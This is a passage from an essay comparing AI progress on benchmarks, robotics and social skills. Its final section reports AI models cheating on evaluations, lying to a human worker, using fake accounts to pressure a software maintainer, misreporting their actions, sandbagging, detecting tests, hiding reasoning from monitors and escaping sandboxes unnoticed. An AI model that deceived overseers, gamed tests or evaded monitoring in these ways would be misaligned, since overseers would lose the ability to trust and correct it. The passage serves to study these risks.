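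### Runs in which the agent cheated

Cheating caused a larger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

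The horizon then depended on what to do with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly had there been no shortcut. Excluding those runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is sensible but slightly circular, because it uses the trend to interpret a new point on the trend.

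Software is convenient to test because a program can score the work quickly and cheaply, but an agent that understands the scoring program can pass without doing the work. On the training view, this problem should get worse as models practise more against automatic scores, unless companies close the loopholes. The fields with the most measurements would then not necessarily have the most trustworthy ones.

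### Whose time counts

How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents performed as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee who already knows the system might do the same work in a few minutes.

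Even similar people take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' own estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in such data are probably somewhat overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

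Leaving out failed human attempts biases horizon estimates in the opposite direction. If four people try a task and only one finishes, in three hours, METR's method records it as a three-hour task, although it is plainly harder than one that all four finish in three hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47% but changes doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, provided that the people timed on the hard tasks were not systematically better than those timed on the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test that assumption without more data from METR.

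### Messy work

Most jobs are messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation, a resource that can run out, or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many applied to each of their longer tasks. Each additional one lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length.

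The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the trend line to those scores would lower the success rate by 47 to 96 percentage points, which can't be right for every paper because it would put many agents' success rates below zero. The trend still suggests that a time horizon measured on clean tasks overstates how well an agent would do on untidy tasks of the same length.

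However, messiness did not slow progress. Between early 2023 and 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. Agents may therefore lag on messy work by months or years rather than face a permanent barrier, although even the messier tasks in this collection are tidier than running a department.

METR has since begun testing less structured work directly. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also claims in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It adds open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but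 models were weaker at judgment than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI that METR's researchers would want to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the training view, since the quality of an evaluation or an argument cannot easily be checked automatically. But these are only two tasks, and the first sets a demanding standard. That result counts less against the models if METR's staff would also rarely find a use for a capable newcomer's design.

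## What robots can do now

Moravec's 1988 claim was about perceiving and moving, so robots test it more directly than exams, puzzles or software tasks do. Robots now deliver food, inspect underwater pipes and pick goods from warehouse shelves, but they still do housework mostly in laboratory trials and demonstration videos. People find nearly all of these jobs easy, so how hard a job is for people can't explain why robots learned some of them years before others.

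### From camera images to movements

Many of the robots that are best at handling objects run on a vision-language-action model. To make one, engineers take a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it to produce movements too. The model receives the latest camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs where the arms and fingers should go next. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

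Newer robot-control models can plan in words before the robot moves. In Google DeepMind's (2025) example of sorting laundry by colour, Gemini Robotics 1.5 first works out that white clothes belong in the white bin and everything else in the black one, then plans steps such as picking up the red sweater.

Much of the training comes from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot by remote control, often hundreds of times for one task. Training makes the model more likely to output what the operator did in the same situation. For Gemini Robotics 2, released in mid-2026, Google DeepMind combined these demonstrations with videos and simulations. According to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, AI models still can't perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

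Imitation has a well-known weakness. The recordings mostly show a skilled person doing the job properly, so a robot that makes a mistake soon sees scenes that few recordings cover. Suppose it goes wrong with a small probability e at each step and never recovers. A mistake spoils every step that remains, so over T steps the expected number of spoiled steps is about

e × T² / 2.

If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step, and a mistake spoils every step from then on, a task of 100 steps has about 5 spoiled steps on average and a task of 200 steps has nearly 20. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. Developers can reduce the problem by training the robot on recorded recoveries from mistakes, or by letting it practise and scoring its attempts.

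### Why handling objects is harder than getting around

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reviewed how well robots could do 14 tasks as of February. Robots had reached at least pilot use in all three navigation tasks, which were carrying people through a building, delivering food and working underwater. Of the 11 object-handling tasks, only picking and placing varied goods in warehouses had reached that stage.

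Their explanation is that small errors matter less in navigation than in grasping. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. It also has to control how hard it grips, because the glass will slip if the grip is too weak and break if it is too strong. Simulators reproduce movement through space better than they reproduce contact, so practice in a simulator is more useful for walking than for grasping.

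Google DeepMind's own results for Gemini Robotics 2, reproduced in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, show how much precision matters. A humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of attempts at screwing one in. The two jobs use the same hand and nearly the same motion, but screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread first. The robot succeeded in 44% of attempts at tying a rubbish bag and 32% of attempts at using a dustpan.

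Robots also have a poor sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Steve Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). Some companies have fitted thousands into a robot's fingertip, but none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Some robot hands match a human hand in one respect, such as the number of ways they can bend, but none combines its flexibility, strength, sensitivity and durability.

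Touch may matter less than experts expected, though. Benjie Holson designed household challenges for robots, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, and thought that both would require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both within months using only cameras. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that more video demonstrations were enough. However, the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average.

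### The shortage of recorded movement

Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) notes that robot models have no comparable store of data. Videos of people at work are plentiful, but they don't record how hard a hand pressed or what joint commands would make a robot do the same.

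A trillion words read aloud at 150 words a minute would last about 110 million hours. A thousand people who each recorded robot movements for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 50 years to match that. An hour of robot data contains far more detail than an hour of speech, so this rough comparison may exaggerate the shortage of robot data. But recording also takes a robot and somebody's working time, whereas the text already existed.

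Simulation is the obvious substitute. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) reports that the company used its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate thousands of simulated trials and digital copies of workplaces for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it announced on 10 November. In this case, a language model helped robots without controlling them.

### Car parts on a production line

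Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took jumbled metal parts from boxes and put them in trays in the order the cars on the line would need them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time.

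This is impressive for a humanoid on a real production line, but Google DeepMind calls it a proof of concept, and Abel points out that a human worker makes almost no mistakes at the same job. If the 96% refers to single parts and the errors are independent, a tray of 20 parts would be entirely right only 44% of the time, compared with 98% if the rate per part were 99.9%.

The figure is also hard to interpret because Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 24 of only 25 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

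Other robots at fixed stations do better with simpler work. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. In three months at a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels, and 99% of them passed the quality check. However, napkins and towels are flat and uniform, and the robot doesn't have to search for them.

### A humanoid in a simulator

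Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models built mainly for text, images and code. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting, layout and details.

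OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt.

The results for household chores were far worse. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Reading a melody and playing it seems harder for a person than moving a shirt from a chair to a washing machine, so this looks like a clear case of Moravec's paradox within a single robot body.

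But piano keys stay in place and only need pressing, while laundry is floppy and has no fixed shape. This difference in physical difficulty may be enough to explain the result, however intellectual each task is. Ten attempts per task are also too few to show the reliability that a factory needs, even if all ten succeed. A robot with a true success rate of 75% would get a perfect score in about one in eighteen sets of ten attempts.

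### Laundry and kitchens in unfamiliar homes

A simulator can vary the furniture, but a real home also has objects and appliances that the simulator's designers didn't anticipate. Rivière and Denain consider adapting to new places and objects the main obstacle for household robots. They found that developers had convincingly shown robots doing this for only two of six household tasks, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom.

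Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, could make beds and put away clothes in homes it hadn't seen, though often not at the first attempt. Like most figures for household robots, these come from the developer. An independent trial in homes the developer didn't choose would be much better evidence.

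Kitchens are harder still. By February robots had loaded dishwashers, wiped counters and cleaned a greasy pan, but none had fully cleaned a kitchen after a meal. The most complete dishwasher demonstration, by the company Figure, included plates, bowls and glasses but no cutlery. Nobody had tested robots with a nearly full dishwasher or with dishes that had food dried on them.

In November 2026 Apple researchers published a trial of a robot in real rooms that it had not scanned or mapped beforehand. According to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026), their system HALO controlled a Unitree G1 using movements learned in simulation. The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 attempts at single tasks across six rooms. The rate fell to 70% for combined tasks, and to 50% when it had to duck past an obstacle, walk to a target and push a box. The robot also did worse on tasks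 with a lot of contact when the camera could not see the object, and the researchers want to add touch sensors.

The speeds that Rivière and Denain collected vary as much as the success rates:

| Task | Setting | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse goods (Amazon's Vulcan) | Area without people | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Folding napkins (DYNA) | Fixed station | 99.4% | 60% of human speed |
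| Sorting parcels (Figure) | One-hour demonstration | About 95% | 4 times slower |
| Folding jeans (Physical Intelligence) | Company tests | 75% | At least 10 times slower |

Being slow matters less at home than in a factory, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work. Needing human help is a bigger problem, because a household robot that often needs a remote operator saves little labour and lets a stranger see into the home. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but people had to take remote control in many unusual situations.

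### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a service. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec worked, steered itself for about 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego while a person controlled the accelerator and brakes. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which six driverless cars completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, 13 years after the contest and 25 years after the minivan's journey.

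Most of that time went into rare situations. Keeping to a lane on a clear motorway was nearly solved in 1995, but a driverless taxi also has to cope with roadworks, police officers' hand signals and pedestrians who step out from behind a van. Showing that it copes also takes a long time. American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

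Driverless taxis are now in widespread use, although Rivière and Denain note that they are still limited to certain areas and sometimes monitored by humans. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly than AI did in the other fields METR compared.

Household robots may take more or less time to develop than self-driving taxis. Dropping a plate is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian, so a company could sell a household robot long before it was as reliable as a taxi. But homes lack the rules and markings of roads, and a household robot has to touch almost everything it works on, while a car has to avoid contact.

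### What demonstration videos leave out

Newman thinks people should largely ignore demonstration videos. A video may show the only success in a hundred attempts. The company may have arranged the scene to avoid anything the robot can't handle, or edited the film to make the robot look faster and more reliable. Newman regards public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games as better evidence, because the organisers can't hide the failures, and there were many spectacular ones.

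To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, a robot would have to do a task about 300 times in a row without failing. No short video can show that many attempts. DYNA's 200,000 towels and Figure's hour of uncut footage of parcel sorting are stronger evidence, though an hour in one place doesn't show whether the robot can handle other kinds of parcel.

Newman's list of missing abilities covers much more than manual dexterity. A robot has to find an object in a cluttered cupboard, decide where to grip it and avoid knocking over whatever is in front. It must replan when a bolt is stuck or a child runs into the kitchen. A robot in a nursing home would need to know whether a hitch in a resident's walk is normal or the start of a fall. Language models have made a lot of progress on some of these problems, especially planning and general knowledge, so the problems on the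 list differ considerably in difficulty.

### Can language models carry robotics forward?

Brooks argued in 1990 that reason and language are simple once a creature can move and sense well. In *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* he says language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. The events of autumn 2026 make this later claim hard to defend in full.

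Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems for controlling robots across many benchmarks. In November, general language models took the top two places, ahead of every model that companies had designed specifically for robots. The ratings work like chess ratings, and the odds that one system outscores another on the same benchmark are

10^(difference in rating / 400).

GPT-6.2 Astra was rated about 800 points above π0, the best system of October 2024, which gave it odds of about 100 to 1 of beating π0. The leading system's odds of beating π0 had doubled every five months for two years, then every five weeks from September 2026. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

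However, a high rank doesn't make a system useful. On the hardest tasks for one set of real robots, the top language model finished one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, mostly because of failed attempts. A single attempt took about three minutes and cost about $12, which would be tolerable if it nearly always worked. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if it kept improving at the pace since September, and about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and most of the improvement in that time came from two models released within eight days of each other.

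Language models can also help robots by writing programs for them. In a trial by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 did a set of tasks with a robot dog while a researcher did little more than plug in the laptop and approve commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model was on average more than 18 times faster than the team that had Claude's help. Much of the work was presumably programming, which language models were already very good at. *Robot-Use Agents* likewise argues that AI agents can operate robots much as they operate software. The essay concedes that slow thinking and internet delays leave long gaps between commands, but its author expects to overcome these limits.

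How well a language model performs with a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. In another study, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Language models showed similar strengths and weaknesses in a simulated contest in October. Four leading models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and similar tasks, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

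In that contest, one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and couldn't lift it. Given instructions to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands straight away. The robot's hands were good enough, but it had needed an instruction that most people would think too obvious to write down.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested an earlier version of Astra on 12 benchmarks and on real robots. It concludes that the model is largely competent at controlling a body but not yet reliable or efficient enough for practical use. That conclusion also seems a fair description of the field at the end of 2026. On the benchmarks, the model could study training examples and take up to ten times the usual number of steps, so the scores show what it can do under generous conditions.

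### Evolution, missing data or hardware

The selection view does worst here. Rivière and Denain chose tasks for their economic value and for whether there was enough evidence to judge them, and robots still lagged on ten of the eleven that involve handling objects. Several are dull chores, such as taking out the rubbish, that nobody would pick to make a philosophical point. (Selection still affects what counts as a robot. Washing machines took over one of the most tiring household jobs decades ago, and people don't think of them as a success in robotics.)

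Hardware is part of the explanation, especially for touch, durability and battery life. Remote control is a simple way to test how much hardware explains. If a person can fold a shirt through a robot's cameras and hands, the robot's body is capable of it, and the software must be what stops the robot from doing it alone. Training by demonstration depends on people being able to complete tasks this way. Hardware is a better explanation for tasks that even a skilled operator can't complete, or can complete only very slowly.

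Physical Intelligence has the best direct evidence on how much robot data matters. For Holson's challenges, it recorded under nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks and used them to train a model that had already learned from a large amount of robot data. That model had the 52% success rate. The company then trained an ordinary vision-language model, which lacked the earlier robot training, on the same demonstrations. This second model never completed a task. On average it got 9% of the way through, compared with 72% for the first model. The earlier robot training therefore mattered a great deal.

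The order in which robots learned physical skills also favours the training view, which suggested that they would walk before they could do ordinary repairs. Evolutionary age alone suggested the reverse. Four-legged robots already deliver food in Britain, while furniture assembly is still in early research.

The evolutionary view is still broadly right. AI has reached research mathematics while robots still can't do housework reliably, and Erdil's forecast that manual trades would take longer to automate than abstract reasoning has been correct so far. Evolution may also explain why people need so little data. A young child learns to handle unfamiliar objects without millions of simulated attempts or a thousand operators recording examples. Either the child's brain has better learning methods or it inherits much of the skill, and evolution would have produced both. More robot data could bring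 robots up to human skill without showing which explanation is correct.

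## When the skills needed for deception appeared

Moravec expected social interaction to be among the last abilities machines would reach. Deception is a social skill that most children learn before they start school. If what is easy for small children is hard for machines, AI should have learned to deceive late, but it learned early, at least in writing.

People supervise AI systems partly by asking them what they did and partly by testing them, and a model that deceives well can defeat both. In this field, a model deceives when it makes a statement that conflicts with information it has and misleading the listener serves some goal. This definition leaves open whether the model has anything like a person's intentions.

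To deceive well, a speaker has to say something false for a purpose, work out what the listener believes, and keep the story consistent afterwards. To pass inspection this way, an AI system also has to recognise when it is being tested.

### How children learn to lie

Parents report that children first lie at about two and a half, according to *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*. In the usual experiment, an adult tells a child not to peek at something tempting, such as a noisy toy under a cover, and then leaves the child alone with it. Most children peek, and the adult then asks whether they did.

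Lying becomes more common through the preschool years. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* gave children ten chances to tell a lie that would help someone else. Three-year-olds lied 1.66 times on average, four-year-olds 4.97 times and five-year-olds 6.70 times. About 42% of the children never lied, so these averages reflect willingness to lie as well as ability.

Psychologists test whether a child understands mistaken beliefs with a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks where Sally will look for it. Most children under four choose the box, where the marble really is. Children therefore start lying a year or more before most of them can pass the test, and *Peeking and lying* questions how deliberate those first lies are. A two-year-old may have learned only that saying "no" avoids trouble.

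Children learn to keep a lie consistent later still. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, children who had denied peeking then had to guess what the toy was. Most of those aged three to five gave themselves away by naming it, while about half of the six- and seven-year-olds pretended not to know. Children's facial expressions are a much weaker clue. *Comparing a Perceptual and an Automated Vision-Based Method for Lie Detection* notes that in most studies adults detect the lies of three- to seven-year-olds at or slightly above chance, although some research suggests that children control their expressions poorly.

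### Deception in other primates

Some parts of deception are much older than language. In the 1970s Emil Menzel showed a young chimpanzee called Belle where food was hidden. A dominant male, Rock, kept taking it from her, and she began to sit on the food or stay away from it until he had gone. Guy Woodruff and David Premack reported in 1979 that chimpanzees could learn to mislead a trainer who kept the food for himself, but this took them many months.

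Later experiments controlled better for simple habit. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that chimpanzees competing with a person for food preferred to approach it by a route the person couldn't see. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked apes' eyes as they watched films in which an actor was mistaken about where something was. The apes tended to look in advance at the place where the actor would wrongly search.

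Apes can hide things from a rival and may have some grasp of what the rival believes. Keeping up a false account through many questions needs language, and no ape does it. The parts of deception therefore have very different ages, which matters on the evolutionary view.

### False statements with a purpose

The earliest sound evidence of deception by machines that use language is from 2017. Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained small neural networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Some of the networks pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up in exchange for something valuable. Nobody had programmed them to do this. They learned it because it helped them get good deals, which earned them points.

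GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on the model, describes the best-known early case of deception by a general language model. Testers gave GPT-4 a task that involved getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had asked it to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. However, a researcher carried out the model's actions and gave it some hints, so the case is weaker evidence of independent action than many retellings suggest.

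By 2026 models were deceiving people who didn't know a test was under way. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt did no real harm.

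Two months later OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model reported on its own work. The company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it was worse than the previous model at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting the actions it had taken. Gangwar (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. None of these accounts gives a rate, so it is hard to know how much worse the model was.

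### What the listener believes

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave language models 40 false-belief tasks like the one about Sally. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions right, including ones in which the character saw the object move and so had a true belief. A model that guessed between two places would pass a task less than once in 250 tries. Models from before late 2022 passed none. GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

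Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed in 2023 that small changes to standard false-belief stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe it held chocolate. Versions of these stories are common in the psychology literature, so a model could do well on the originals by completing a familiar text.

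In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), Thilo Hagendorff tested whether models could use such beliefs to deceive. In one kind of story, a burglar wants the more valuable of two objects and asks which room it is in. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer 99% of the time. When the listener expected a lie and the model had to take that into account, GPT-4 still deceived the listener 71% of the time after reasoning step by step. Earlier models could do neither. The stories give the model little reason to be honest, so these figures measure skill more than dishonesty.

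Newer models still have a weak point that resembles the transparent bag problem. In *CogToM*, GPT-5.1 did far better on questions about hidden emotions than on questions about whether someone who has seen a thing knows about it. That weakness would matter to a deceiver in a room with other people, but very little to one who only writes messages.

### Keeping the story straight

A false answer is easy to catch if the model contradicts itself when someone asks again. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 play a stock trader. Under pressure to make money, it often traded on an illegal tip, then usually hid the reason for the trade from its manager. When the manager asked directly, GPT-4 usually repeated the lie.

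Better evidence came in December 2024, again from Apollo. Alexander Meinke and colleagues put several models in situations where acting secretly would serve a goal they had been given, then questioned them about it. OpenAI's o1 remained deceptive in more than 85% of follow-up questions, while other models disclosed their actions far more readily.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on tests of models before release, including one in which researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it once the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The result covers only models that were told to leave content out.

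Models also need to write down less than they used to. With no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a good competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems. A supervisor who checks a model's account against its written reasoning therefore has less to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

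### Recognising a test

Children in the peeking experiment don't suspect that the adult has set it up, and there is no standard age at which they would. At least one study has compared adults with models. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests of AI and some from ordinary use, and asked models and people to tell them apart. The score was the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

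There had been hints a year earlier. In March 2024 an Anthropic employee described a test in which Claude 3 Opus had to find one sentence about pizza toppings in a mass of unrelated documents. The model wrote that someone might have put the sentence there to see if it was paying attention. It was right that the sentence was a test, but this is a single anecdote.

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

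Every case was a test, so the 96% measures how often the model suspected a test, not how well it can tell tests from ordinary jobs. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests but also in 20% of ordinary jobs, and one job in a hundred was a test, more than 95% of its suspicions would be false alarms. A model that suspects tests indiscriminately can score 96%, and so can one that recognises them, so only their behaviour on ordinary work would show the difference.

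Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower because it measures something narrower. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model judges whether treating the situation as a test affected a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports this effect in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These four figures, at least, come from the same procedure and suggest a steady rise. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test.

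In an early outside experiment on this question, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut. In half the trials, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards), but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. It also tested what the models did when told about a test, not whether they would notice one themselves. But if the result holds, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look better behaved than it is.

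### Ability and inclination

A rate of deceptive answers mixes how often a model tries to deceive with how often it succeeds:

rate of successful deception = share of cases in which it tries × success rate when it tries.

*An experimental investigation of association between children's lying and behavior problems* describes antisocial lying as typically declining in middle childhood, as moral awareness and self-control develop. Children who lie less as they grow older have not become worse at lying, so skill at deception needs to be considered separately from how often it is used.

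AISI's December report gives figures for both factors. Researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of cases. When it tried, it escaped from the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, whereas no earlier model had reached 15%. If it refused as often in that sandbox as it did overall, it succeeded in about 16% of all cases there (0.36 × 0.45). A much less skilled model that never refused could have nearly the same success rate. AISI tested a version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

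Anthropic measured something closer to inclination, by giving models a deliberately weak sandbox and seeing whether they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. So between these generations the ability to escape unnoticed seems to have risen, while the tendency to break out fell by more than a factor of ten, at least in tests.

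The same split appears in work on models that deliberately do badly on a test. AISI found in late 2025 that some models could do this when prompted, but had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues separately that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from their known misbehaviour is low. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken the evidence for both claims.

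Newer models are not consistently more or less inclined to deceive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was also less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be small. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but reported its own actions less faithfully.

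### Do the tests cause the behaviour?

Most of this evidence comes from designed scenarios. A story about a burglar or an illegal stock tip may prompt a model to lie, and a model that suspects a test may be playing along. These are good reasons not to read Hagendorff's 99% as a forecast of everyday behaviour. They do little to weaken claims about ability, because a model must be able to lie well to do so in a story.

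The obvious reply is AISI's July incident, in which the maintainer was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 11% and 35%, and not all of those actions were deceptive.

But the model may have believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rerunning the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when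 a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

This seems right to me for Mythos 5, but less so for four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. If the models believed what they were told, they were not deceiving anyone.

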